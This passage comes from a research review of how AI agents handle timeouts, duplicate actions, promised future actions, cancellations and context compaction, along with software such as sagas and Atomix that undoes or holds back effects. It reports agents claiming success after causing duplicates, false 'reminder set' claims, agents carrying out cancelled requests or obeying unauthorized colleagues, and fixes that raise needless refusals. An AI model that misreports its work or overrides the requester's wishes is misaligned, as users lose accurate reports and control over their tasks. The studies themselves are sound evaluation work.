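| Resend | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Resend with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then resend if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Resending during the change fails because it repeats work that is already done. Checking first worked in only one of the four workflows, a cloud deployment in which the new version was already running but users were still on the old one. The check detected the new version, which prevented a second deployment, and the agent then moved the users to it.

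In the other three cases, agents could not know the state, or knowing it was not enough. In one, Git, a program that tracks versions of files, had left a lock file that blocked further changes. In another, a half-finished upload did not appear in the storage service's public records, so agents uploaded the data again. In the third, an interrupted database change left some tables in place but no record that it had started.

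These results seem to conflict with Li's, in which keys eliminated duplicates in half-finished batches, because the services in the two studies had different contracts for keys. Each of Li's keys covers a whole batch, and a service that receives the key again resumes the batch where it stopped. In Sah and colleagues' workflows, each key covered a single call, and the service had no instructions for finishing an action that involved several changes.

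### How wording changes the decision

Small changes to an agent's instructions can change how it recovers. When Li removed the closing request to perform every action exactly once, the duplicate rate for six models rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. The rate on redelivery hardly changed, at 74% and 75%. On the faults that a check could resolve, the rate rose most for the weaker models, from 29% to 51%, compared with 4% to 7% for the frontier models. The duplicate rates in Li's main results may therefore be lower than they would be with ordinary instructions.

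Liu and colleagues found an even larger effect with RetryBench, which tests one decision at a time. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, that a request had timed out and that a lookup had found nothing. They also gave it the original key and explained that resending with that key was safe and that a different key gave no protection. In some versions, they added one line with a second key that did not belong to the request.

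| Description of the second key | Reused the original key | Resent without protection | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key shown | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

Every unprotected retry used the second key, possibly because the word "recovery" suggested that it was meant for this situation. Three other phrases that called it a recovery key had a similar effect, with safe reuse in 27 of 120 decisions, compared with 113 of 120 for three neutral phrases.

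The explicit disclaimer in the last row was accurate, but it also made the model more hesitant. Its wording mattered too. The model reused the original key in 39 of 40 decisions with "not suggested for use", but in only 25 with "not an endorsement".

Two related OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reused the original key in all 40 decisions under every description in the table, so the weakness is not common to all models of that generation. Liu and colleagues ran the models with reasoning turned off, and Luna might have interpreted the contract more accurately with reasoning on.

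A second experiment changed the order of the possible actions in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first. This prompt did not explain the contract, so the result shows that order affected the models' choices, but not which order leads to better decisions.

Advice on how to recover can also make agents less likely to succeed. Gupta gave agents on a real GitLab installation either a list of unfinished steps with guidance or a neutral reminder to take another turn. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 124 of 216 runs with the list and 142 with the reminder. In 20 cases, only the reminder led to success, and all of them involved a rate limit of one or five seconds. The agents that received the guidance made no further tool calls and reported that they could not finish. The guidance ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete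 if any step remained blocked. This may have led them to stop too soon, but Gupta could not isolate the cause.

A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also did worse with guidance in a separate experiment, succeeding less often in 17 matched pairs and more often in none. Revised guidance later raised the number of correct final states on new tasks from 142 to 161 out of 192. Gupta's software blocked duplicate writes in every condition, so these results concern only unfinished work.

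### Actions left undone

In AGIBenchmark, Zhu and colleagues gave agents an unclear status after a change, and the usual failure was a missing effect rather than a duplicate. The status was "submitted", "pending" or "processing", with a note that the result was not yet confirmed. The agent could find out what had happened in every task.

The agents received this reply in 310 runs. The agent's first successful follow-up was a relevant check in 63 runs and a retry in 12. In the other 235, the agent did neither. The change had not taken effect in 116 of those 235 runs, and none of the 116 reached the goal. The change had taken effect in the remaining 119, and 52 of them reached the goal.

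Duplicates were much rarer. Among the 157 runs in which the change had taken effect and the agent received the unclear reply, at most 17 could have contained a duplicate.

The strongest models in the test, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, each completed 11 of the 12 tasks with ordinary replies. With ambiguous replies, each task had one run in which the change had taken effect and one in which it had not. The two models completed only 11 and 12 of these 24 runs.

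LIMBO's agents almost always completed the task when a timed-out request had failed. The wording of the reply may explain part of the difference from Zhu and colleagues' results, because "processing" suggests that the service will finish the work, while a timeout suggests a problem. But Zhu and colleagues also used weaker models on harder tasks, and their agents often failed even with ordinary replies, so the two experiments can't show how much of the difference is due to wording.

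### Reports of success after a duplicate

Agents rarely told the user about the duplicates they had caused. Li's main experiment had 1,279 runs with at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also left the list of uncertain operations empty, although it was asked to provide one.

In most of these cases, the agent probably had no evidence of the duplicate. Li's results imply that about 85% of the duplicates came from late commits and redeliveries, which give the agent little sign of them. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post a release announcement on LinkedIn and received a timeout. It did not find the post in the list of posts, so it posted again, checked the list again and reported success. The original post then appeared as well.

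The duplicate did not exist yet when that agent wrote its report, but the agent had already received a timeout on its first attempt. An accurate report would have listed the LinkedIn post as uncertain and included a warning that a second copy might still appear, so that someone could check later and delete the duplicate.

Agents also reported work as finished without checking whether an action had happened. In Zhu and colleagues' test, 214 of the 235 runs without a successful check or retry ended with the agent submitting its work as usual. A user who relies on the final report could miss a duplicate charge or a charge that never went through.

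### Whether the model, the harness or the contract matters most

Li describes two other experiments on this question. In *Did It Happen?*, Sun (2026) used 81 software engineering templates to give five models identical timeouts whether or not their actions had taken effect. The models blindly repeated the action about half the time unless they could check its status or had a stable key. In *IdempotencyBench*, Gopnal Swamy (2026) counted duplicates under several retry rules and argued that exactly-once behavior depends on the system that executes the actions, not on the prompt. Its reported results come from scripted agents, which follow fixed rules instead of using a language model, so they cannot show how a better model would behave.

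Each experiment could find an effect only from something that it varied.

| Experiment | What it varied | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Model, harness, contract and fault | Model for faults that a check can resolve, contract for late commits and redeliveries |
| Sah and colleagues | Model, harness, recovery method, contract and timing | Recovery rose from 33% to 97% when every service honored keys |
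| Mansoor and colleagues | Wrapper and fault level | Duplicates fell from 72–76% to 20% with the wrapper |
| Liu and colleagues | Wording, action order and model | Safe reuse of the key ranged from 10 to 39 of 40 decisions |
| Zhu and colleagues | Model and whether the action took effect | Some models completed almost every ordinary task and others none |

Two of the five, Li's and Sah and colleagues', compared models, harnesses and contracts. In UndoBench's main experiment, the harness made almost no difference. The conditional recovery rate was 47.0% with a simple tool-calling loop and 46.5% with LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Li also tested finished products as harnesses, and estimated each factor's share of the differences in duplicates that a statistical model could explain. For faults that an immediate check could resolve, the choice of AI model accounted for 53%, the contract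 for 30% and the harness for 3%. For late commits and redeliveries, the contract accounted for 81%, the AI model for 8% and the harness for 0%.

These percentages depend on what Li chose to compare. In the harness experiment, which used only frontier models, the model's share on faults that a check could resolve was 39% instead of 53%. Li also decided to separate the two groups of faults only after registering the original analysis plan, although the proofs about late commits give a clear basis for the split.

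The small share for harnesses means that the three products behaved alike, but harness design can still matter. Automatic retries, which a harness can perform, cut exactly-once success by 22 percentage points. They also probably explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse in UndoBench than in LIMBO. It caused duplicates in 14% of LIMBO runs with faults that a check could resolve, and in 66% of UndoBench runs with a rule that resent failed calls. When Li turned on automatic retries, all four models tested, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, had duplicate rates of about 50%.

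The number of decisions in a run also affects the results. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests without keys, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, the same model caused duplicates in 65% of late-commit runs. An agent in LIMBO has up to 40 tool calls and a task to finish, so it can be cautious at first and still resend later. The two experiments used different instructions and settings, so they don't show that extra turns alone caused the difference.

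For a team choosing what to fix first, the combined evidence favors turning off automatic retries for actions that are unsafe to repeat and adding idempotency keys to the services it controls. Both changes help with any model. A stronger model helps most with tools that lack keys but have lookups that return up-to-date results.

### From injected faults to ordinary work

The duplicate rates in these experiments apply to runs with a fault, so they don't show how often users would be affected. Li put a fault in almost every run, and Mansoor and colleagues used timeout rates of up to 35%. None of the experiments measured how often late commits or redeliveries happen in real services. Li also chose the range of delays in the waiting test, and waiting would look much better with a service whose requests nearly always finish within a minute.

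Apart from Gupta's GitLab installation, the services were mostly simulated. Their behavior followed published documentation, but the researchers chose what share of the tools accepted idempotency keys or had up-to-date lookups, and the average duplicate rate depends on that share.

The tasks were few and short. Li used 12 task templates or workflows in the main tests, as did Sah and colleagues, while Liu and colleagues used four and Mansoor and colleagues two. Repeating them thousands of times does not show how agents handle other kinds of work. The longest of Li's tasks had about ten changes, so the experiment provides little evidence about runs long enough for a harness to trim the record of an earlier action. Differences between harnesses might be larger in such runs.

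Newer models have replaced some of those that Li tested in September 2026. On faults that a check can resolve, the duplicate rate was 83% for GPT-4.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra, so further progress is likely to help mainly users of cheaper models. Late commits leave more room for improvement, because a model can learn to ask for help or report uncertainty instead of resending. Redelivery will still cause duplicates wherever tools do not honor idempotency keys, however good the model is.

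## Experiments on the promises agents make

Agents also take on obligations when they promise to do something later. The user may then rely on a reminder that never comes, or the agent may carry out a request that a colleague has cancelled. Two studies from October 2026 tested such promises. Tang and colleagues examined whether agents could keep them, and Wei and colleagues examined what agents did when someone tried to cancel one.

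### Promises that the agent cannot keep

A chatbot that answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" often cannot do it, because it runs only when the user writes. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, a promise of a later action that nothing in the agent's setup can carry out. A tester can detect one from a single reply and a list of what the agent can do. An agent with the right tool can still fail by promising without calling the tool or by reporting an action it never took.

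| Failure | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for the action | "I'll email you the summary" | An email tool |
| No scheduler | "I'll remind you tomorrow" | A way to run again tomorrow |
| No power to bind a colleague | "A colleague will call you back" | A tool that assigns work to staff |
| No enabling call | "I'll remind you at 9 am", from an agent with a scheduler | The call that sets the reminder |
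| False claim | "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" | Any call that set a reminder |

The experiment used 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", in five setups. One setup had no tools, and another had only a clock, a calculator and a document search. The other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a tool for passing work to human staff.

Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, given no tools and no information about when they would run again, failed in 45.9% of replies. Empty commitments appeared in 37.2% of all replies and false claims in 8.7%. In another 41.2%, the models openly declined or explained how users could do the task themselves, so they often recognized the limit, but not reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies and made no false claims in any setup, but it was also the judge, so it graded its own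 replies.

The 45.9% failure rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. Tang and colleagues found almost no suitable requests in public chat logs, so they wrote about half of the 293 requests from templates. The open models failed on 52% of the templated requests and 26% of those adapted from voice-assistant commands. Requests to remember something for the next conversation had the highest failure rate, at 82%. The automatic checker also flagged some replies that human annotators considered acceptable. Tang and colleagues corrected for those false alarms, but not for failures the checker missed, and put the overall failure rate at no less than 31.5%.

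Each extra tool helped only with the promises it could support. A scheduler lowered the failure rate to 14.8%, but the models still promised emails they could not send. The open models also failed to make the necessary tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These rates exclude replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder.

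The agent's role affected what it promised. Promises about what other people would do made up 1.3% of the open models' empty promises when the instructions described a general assistant without tools, and 27.3% when they described a support agent for a utility company. A company that deploys such a support agent therefore has particular reason to give it a way to assign work to staff.

### What the fixes cost in needless refusals

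Tang and colleagues tested three fixes. The first adds a few factual sentences to the instructions, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second adds rules, including one against promising a later action without scheduling it. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. A needless refusal is one where the agent declines a request it has the tools to fulfil. The table gives results for the four open models.

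| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Rules | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Without tools, the agent could not fulfil any of these requests, so stating the facts could not cause needless refusals, and it nearly halved the failures. With a scheduler, the same facts made no difference, because they covered what the model could not do and included no instruction to call the tool. The rules included that instruction, but the share of promises made without the necessary call did not fall, and the models refused more than twice as many reminders they could have set.

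Rewriting had the best results, but it only changes the text of the reply. If the agent promised a reminder without scheduling it, rewriting corrects the false claim but doesn't schedule the reminder. The checker that selected replies for rewriting also graded the results, so any failure it missed would be absent from both counts. With the memory tool, rewriting raised needless refusals by 5 percentage points.

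Some deployed software already has a rule of this kind. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, the instructions for the agent program Letta Code require it to schedule a future run for any commitment that extends beyond the current turn.

Tang and colleagues checked only that the agent called a suitable tool, such as a scheduler, which does not prove that the agent will keep its promise. A reminder set for the wrong day would pass this check. They also did not follow any promise to its due date.

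### One room booking, from promise to execution

Wei and colleagues studied promises that an agent can keep. They ran six models through 1,440 scripted episodes in a simulated company chat. The earlier example of Alice's room booking shows how an episode works:

1. Alice asks the assistant to book Maple for Friday once the agenda is final.
2. The assistant promises to do so. The researchers wrote this reply themselves, so every model starts from the same promise.
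3. Colleagues chat and ask the assistant unrelated questions.
4. Someone tells the assistant not to book the room.
5. After more chat, a program announces that the agenda is final.
6. The assistant either books the room or doesn't.

If Alice cancels, the assistant should not book. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B replied to her, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday." A few turns later, the program announced that the agenda was final, which was the original condition for booking, and the model booked Maple anyway. Wei and colleagues call this error an override.

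If the cancellation comes from Bob, a colleague with no say over Alice's request, the assistant should still book the room or check with her. Without a written policy, the larger models usually dropped the promise without asking anyone, an unauthorized release that would leave Alice without a room. In a run with a policy, GPT-6.1 Sol avoided this error by messaging Alice. It learned that she still needed Maple, told Bob, and booked the room after confirming that it was free.

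The researchers used room bookings to tune their prompts, so the rates below come from six other kinds of promise, such as ordering equipment or deploying software. Under the one-paragraph policy, only the requester or someone they had named could cancel a request, and the assistant had to check with the requester if anyone else tried. Each cell gives the rate without the policy, then with it.

| Model | Carried out a cancelled promise | Dropped a promise on the word of someone with no right to cancel | Dropped a promise that nobody cancelled |
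|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67%, 62% | 18%, 13% | 8%, 6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53%, 43% | 19%, 5% | 8%, 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32%, 25% | 61%, 56% | 64%, 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21%, 49% | 58%, 24% | 36%, 28% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4%, 8% | 64%, 21% | 31%, 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0%, 0% | 28%, 1% | 17%, 17% |

The last column gives a baseline for forgetting, which is how often each model dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. Llama dropped these about as often as cancelled ones, so its 61% is weak evidence about whom it obeys. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% comes entirely from promises to post an announcement, because the request left out the text and the model asked for it instead of making it up.

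Small models mostly failed by overriding, while larger ones mostly gave in too easily. After a direct cancellation from a colleague of equal rank, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. GPT-6.1 Sol's average rate is much lower because it usually asked the requester when a colleague only hinted that the action was unnecessary, or when the cancellation came from a bot.

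The policy corrected most of the larger models' unauthorized releases, because those models lacked a rule. It did little to reduce the small models' overrides and made GPT-6 Luna's more frequent. Allowing two small models to reason before answering reduced overrides from 67% to 33% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 9% for Gemma. Without the policy, however, both models dropped more promises when they reasoned, on the word of people who had no right to cancel them.

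In some episodes, the requester cancelled the promised action and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all. Without the policy, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs, often acting immediately, before the original condition was met. GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the colleague in 8% of runs.

### A commitment ledger that the agent keeps

To find out what information the agents lacked, Wei and colleagues added a note to each message that listed the open promise and who it was made to. Unauthorized releases fell for most models, but overrides rose from 53% to 74% for Gemma and from 21% to 37% for GPT-6 Luna. The note still listed the promise as open after the requester had cancelled it. When the researchers added a status line that recorded valid cancellations, overrides fell to 32% for Gemma and 3% for GPT-6 Luna.

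The researchers wrote these notes knowing the right answer. A deployed agent would have to keep its own record, so Wei and colleagues gave five models a commitment ledger, with tools to add promises and update their status. The harness showed each model its ledger after every new message. Unlike an effect ledger, the commitment ledger contains whatever the agent writes.

The table shows overrides without the policy and the share of episodes the agent handled correctly with it. To handle some episodes correctly, the agent also had to tell the requester why it had dropped the promise.

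| Model | Overrides, no ledger | Overrides, ledger | Correct, policy only | Correct, policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 44% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 4% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 24% | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 63% | 73% |

Without the policy, the ledger made unauthorized releases more common. When someone with no right to cancel tried to do so, the models recorded the cancellation as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, then acted on that entry. The policy and the ledger therefore work best together, because the policy defines who may cancel and the ledger preserves the result until the agent has to act. Of the five gains over the policy alone, only GPT-6 Luna's is clearly larger than chance would explain.

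### Remembering to act at the right time

An agent can also fail to keep a promise that nobody cancelled. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this ability over a simulated week with 81 tasks, such as sending an email at 11:50 or completing a form once it appeared on a website. At each of 80 steps, the agent chose an everyday activity and decided whether any task was due. It could first check a clock, an inbox and nine other sources.

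Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, in several setups. They scored agents by F1, which falls when an agent misses a task or acts when none is due. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 79.1%, while the average across models was 65.1% in the best setup. Agents had particular difficulty when a later message changed a task's time or trigger, acting at the right step at most 47.2% of the time in any setup. In one run, a rescheduled task fell due at the same moment as a routine dose of medicine, and the agent handled only the dose.

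In PM-Bench, the eight models together took 199 actions that were not due when they had no to-do list, and 134 when they updated one at every step. Prompting them every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking the sources raised the number to 489. The benchmark can't show whether agents repeat completed tasks, because it removes each task from the menu once the agent has done it.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing repetition. It measures whether models give a useful reminder without being asked, and whether they stay silent once the matter is settled. For example, a user mentions putting a cello in a taxi's trunk and later says, "I've arrived." GPT-5.2 at high reasoning gave the right reminder in 98% of straightforward cases, but stayed silent in only 44% of cases where the conversation had already removed the need for one. The older GPT-4o stayed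 silent in 83% of those cases but gave only 63% of the needed reminders. An extra reminder is a minor annoyance to the user, but an agent that did the same when writing to customers would send them duplicate notices.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people sometimes act again on intentions they have already carried out. The paper's software, Pro-Memory, keeps a list of pending intentions and removes a one-time intention as soon as the agent issues the action. Compared with using no memory system, Pro-Memory reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's missed tasks on PM-Bench from 57% to 25% and its false alarms from 23% to 10%. The comparison tests the whole system, so it does not show how much the removal rule contributed.

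Like at-most-once execution, that rule leaves an email unsent if the request gets lost. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that issuing an action does not prove that the user's goal has been met. For actions with outside effects, a safer list would keep the intention, marked "issued, unconfirmed", with its idempotency key until a read-back or an acknowledgement showed whether the action had succeeded.

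What wakes the agent also matters for recurring work. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents carry out standing instructions over several simulated weeks of real news, market and social-media data. In one setup, the agent chose how long to sleep before continuing. In another, it managed a list of scheduled jobs that woke it at set times.

On two tasks that required a web browser, agents that used scheduled jobs did better than agents that slept, which sometimes skipped entire days. In one run, a Claude Haiku agent delivered a news digest every day for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. Even with a scheduled job that woke it on time, another agent missed its notifications because it decided to wait "until more comments are settled before notification". Results varied more between repeated runs of the same setup than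 between models or ways of waking the agent, so one successful month is weak evidence of reliability.

### After the harness shortens the context

The record of a promise or a completed action can also drop out of the agent's context. Many harnesses shorten a long context by replacing older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. Each new summary builds on the previous one, so repeated compaction can only discard more of the original record, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out.

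In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do immediately after compaction, using the model MiniMax-M3 in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. At 590 points where compaction occurred, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, either with its recent history intact or with the new summary. This produced 4,640 short runs.

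On the first step, the summary led to about 11 more failed actions and about 3 more exact repeats of earlier tool calls per 100 runs. The gap in repeats widened on the second step. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model for its next action at the point where a run had ended. With a summary limited to about 2,000 tokens, it stopped in 45% of samples, compared with 67% when it had the full history. An agent that does not recognize that it has finished may keep acting and could repeat earlier actions.

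These results do not give a rate of duplicate emails or payments. Min and colleagues count a harmless repeated lookup the same way as a repeated change. They also used context limits of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, which force compaction far more often than larger limits would.

Agents sometimes repeat calls even when they haven't forgotten anything. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that 81% of the repeated calls in one group of models re-checked a value that was still in memory. With compaction, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs on one set of tasks reached 100 or more calls, and without it none did. If an agent repeats calls to re-check facts it still has, restoring lost facts would not stop the repetition.

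The summary can also prompt the wrong action. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs and found that in 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. The agent could not tell which entries recorded real results and which were guesses by the model that wrote the summary. If a summary lists "send the refund notice" as the next step after the agent has already sent it, the customer may well receive a second one. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) argues that an agent that doesn't know what was removed has little reason to look for it, so the agent may not check whether it already sent the notice.

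A harness can reduce this risk by keeping records of open promises, sent actions and their idempotency keys out of the summary and showing them to the model unchanged. Wei and colleagues did this with the commitment ledger in their harness, but did not test whether the ledger still worked after compaction. A direct test would compact an agent's context after it sends an email, let the agent continue, and count the emails in an effect ledger. None of these compaction studies reports such a count.

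### Many promises at once

Most of these experiments test one promise at a time, with people who follow a script. Tang and colleagues examine a single reply. Wei and colleagues use episodes of 10 or 29 steps, each containing one promise. Only the requester answers the agent's questions, and always does so immediately and truthfully. A real requester might be on holiday, or might cancel and then reconsider.

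Neither PM-Bench nor ReLiveGym measures how obligations to different people accumulate. PM-Bench has dozens of tasks, but they are the user's own errands, so the agent does not have to weigh one person's claim against another's. ReLiveGym covers several weeks, but each agent follows one standing instruction.

Suppose the assistant promises Maple to Alice for Friday, and the next day promises it to Dana for the same hour. It has the booking tool, schedules both bookings and receives no cancellation. Each promise would pass Tang and colleagues' check, and Wei and colleagues' rules about who may cancel would not reveal the conflict. The error exists only in the combination of the two promises, as when the merchant offers one unit of stock to five customers.

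Multiplying the failure rates for single promises can't predict how an agent will handle ten open promises at once, because it might confuse their conditions, apply a cancellation to the wrong one, or run out of time to keep them all. Measuring this would require weeks of simulated work in which several people compete for the same rooms, budgets and working hours and can change their minds. At the end, the tester could use an inventory of open obligations to count the promises the agent can no longer keep.

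## Trials of software that holds back, undoes or records effects

Several research teams have built software that sits between an agent and its tools and handles part of the recovery. It can undo completed steps when a later one fails, keep a log so that a restarted program does not repeat finished work, or hold an email until the rest of the task has succeeded. No single method works for every action, so most prototypes combine methods.

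### Cancelling steps in reverse order

A database normally carries out a transaction, or group of changes, either completely or not at all. Other work may have to wait until it finishes. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a saga, a sequence of shorter transactions that lets other work run in between. The system guarantees that either every shorter transaction succeeds or compensating transactions make up for the ones that already ran.

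Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this idea to agents. They pair each step Tᵢ with a compensation Cᵢ, such as a booking with its cancellation. If step j fails, the software runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

If an agent has booked a hotel and then a train but can't book a flight, the software cancels the train first and then the hotel. The order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. For example, if an agent opens a customer account and adds a subscription to it, closing the account first could make the subscription impossible to cancel.

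The sequence starts at Cⱼ₋₁ on the assumption that the failed step had no effect. If the flight booking timed out, the airline may still issue a ticket, and the user would then have a flight but no hotel. A cancellation can time out too, so *The Saga Pattern*, an introduction to the method, requires every compensation to be idempotent and safe to retry.

### Compensation by a model and by fixed code

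In SagaLLM, a language model plans the task and writes the code that carries it out, including the compensations. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and puts the rollback in fixed code. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then prompts a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC works backwards through the log, cancels what it can, and reports its actions to the agent.

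RAC requires pairs of tools in which one reverses the other. A developer can supply these pairs, or a tool's own description can contain them. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model's guess. If it finds no reversing tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects, so a rollback would skip an email that had already been sent. The automatic retry can also duplicate an action whose reply was lost, unless the tool detects repeated calls.

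Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, a plain agent, and an agent whose prompt explained how to recover. On five existing planning tasks whose descriptions mentioned the possible failures, the plain agent succeeded in every run, so compensation software could improve little. They then wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. The table shows how many runs out of three succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

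| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights, the last of which always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

On the flight task, RAC recorded 15 compensations, although cancelling the first two bookings would have been enough. For the task with permanent breakdowns, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits, and it replanned ten times, used five million tokens and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. With real suppliers, each compensation could have incurred a fee or sent someone a notice.

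Perera and colleagues could not run the published SagaLLM code and got no reply from its authors, so they repaired it themselves. The results may partly reflect those repairs. The ranking also changed with a stronger model, GPT-5.4. The plain agent then handled the permanent breakdowns in all three runs, and none of the four systems completed the flight task. Three runs per task are too few to explain the difference.

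### Replaying recorded results after a crash

A durable log protects against a different failure, a crash in the program that runs the agent. The small program pkg.go.dev's *once* (2026) shows how this works for a welcome email:

1. The program saves a key for the email, with the status "running".
2. It sends the email.
3. It saves the result under the same key.
4. If the whole script later restarts, the program finds the saved result and returns it without sending the email again.

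In a longer workflow, the restarted program goes through its finished steps this way and resumes at the first one without a result. A crash between steps 2 and 3 is the weak point. According to the program's page on pkg.go.dev, the status "running" can mean that the command is still running or that it died before saving its result. Diagrid's *Does a framework-agnostic runner guarantee exactly-once execution for side effects* gives a similar warning about the company's own commercial product and tells developers to add idempotency keys. Li likewise found that software on the agent's side can't do more than the tool contract allows.

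A restarted program therefore needs a rule for unfinished records. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that checks a whole task before releasing its effects. After a restart, the prototype cancels an unfinished task if nothing has run yet. If the task stopped partway through running commands, a person has to review it. The prototype resends a dispatched message only if it has evidence that the first dispatch never finished.

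In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested crashes by stopping their software 50 times at each of four points while it was changing a local database. No change happened twice. In the 100 trials where the crash came before the change, the change never happened. They did not test crashes with an outside service, such as a mail provider.

A restart can also go wrong if the model writes its tool calls again, because it may round a number differently or add a field, as the tianpan.co blog post *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) points out. The software should therefore log the model's exact tool call before sending it, so that a restart can reuse the call.

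### A travel booking in Atomix

Atomix combines compensation with holding back effects. A developer writes a short adapter for each tool that specifies what the tool changes and whether those changes are reversible.

| Kind of effect | Example | When it happens | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | At once | Atomix cancels it, sometimes for a fee |
| Bufferable | Change to data in memory | When the task commits | Atomix discards it |
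| Irreversible | Email | When the task commits | Atomix discards it |

To commit a task is to make its effects final. Suppose an agent has to book a hotel, a flight and a car, then email the traveller a confirmation:

1. The agent calls the three reservation tools. They run at once, and the agent receives the providers' real confirmations.
2. The agent calls the email tool. The adapter holds the email and replies that it is queued.
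3. When no calls are still running, the harness seals the transaction, so that no further actions can join it.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier task can still change the same reservations.
5. It accepts the reservations as final, releases the email and reports that the task has committed.

If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations, starting with any that depend on others, and discards the unsent confirmation email. The traveller may still owe the hotel a cancellation fee.

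The fourth step prevents two agents from interfering with each other. Each transaction T has a number e(T), and each resource r, such as a reservation, has a marker called frontier(r). The marker reaches a given number only after every lower-numbered transaction that touches r has finished. T can commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T)

for every resource that it read or changed. If an earlier transaction has changed something that T relied on, T starts again with the new information. In one simulated test, four agents tried to cancel or edit the same order. Atomix allowed no conflicting changes in 100 runs, compared with about five per run without protection.

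### How often tasks succeeded under faults

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated retail customer service with GPT-4.1. Each tool call had a fixed chance of a fault, such as a lost reply, a timeout or a redelivery. A run counted as a clean success if the agent completed the task without leaving duplicates or unfinished cancellations.

| Method | No faults | 10% fault rate | 30% fault rate |
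|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Six other methods | 50–60% | 23–40% | 0–7% |

Checkpoint replay saves the agent's state at intervals and, after a fault, reruns the work from the last saved point. The other methods included compensation alone and no protection. Atomix's 57% success rate with faults is close to its rate without them, so most of its failures probably came from the model rather than the faults. Each fault-free rate comes from only ten runs, while the others come from 30 each, which may be why Atomix appears to do better with a few faults than with none.

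The difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay could easily be due to chance. In a larger comparison at the 10% fault rate, Atomix succeeded in 67 of 114 runs and checkpoint replay in 61.

Atomix's lead over the other methods varied between tests. An alternative that combines locks, a log and rollback succeeded in only 3% of retail runs at the 30% fault rate. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, it reached 48%, against 57% for Atomix. When faults on the retail tasks came in bursts of three, Atomix succeeded in 67% of runs and an unprotected agent in 60%.

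Much of Atomix's benefit came from handling lost acknowledgements. When these were the only fault, Atomix succeeded in 63% of runs and the unprotected agent in 30%. When redelivery was the only fault, the unprotected agent did slightly better, succeeding in 73% of runs against 67% for Atomix, but a difference that small means little in 30 runs.

### Why compensation and replay leaked emails

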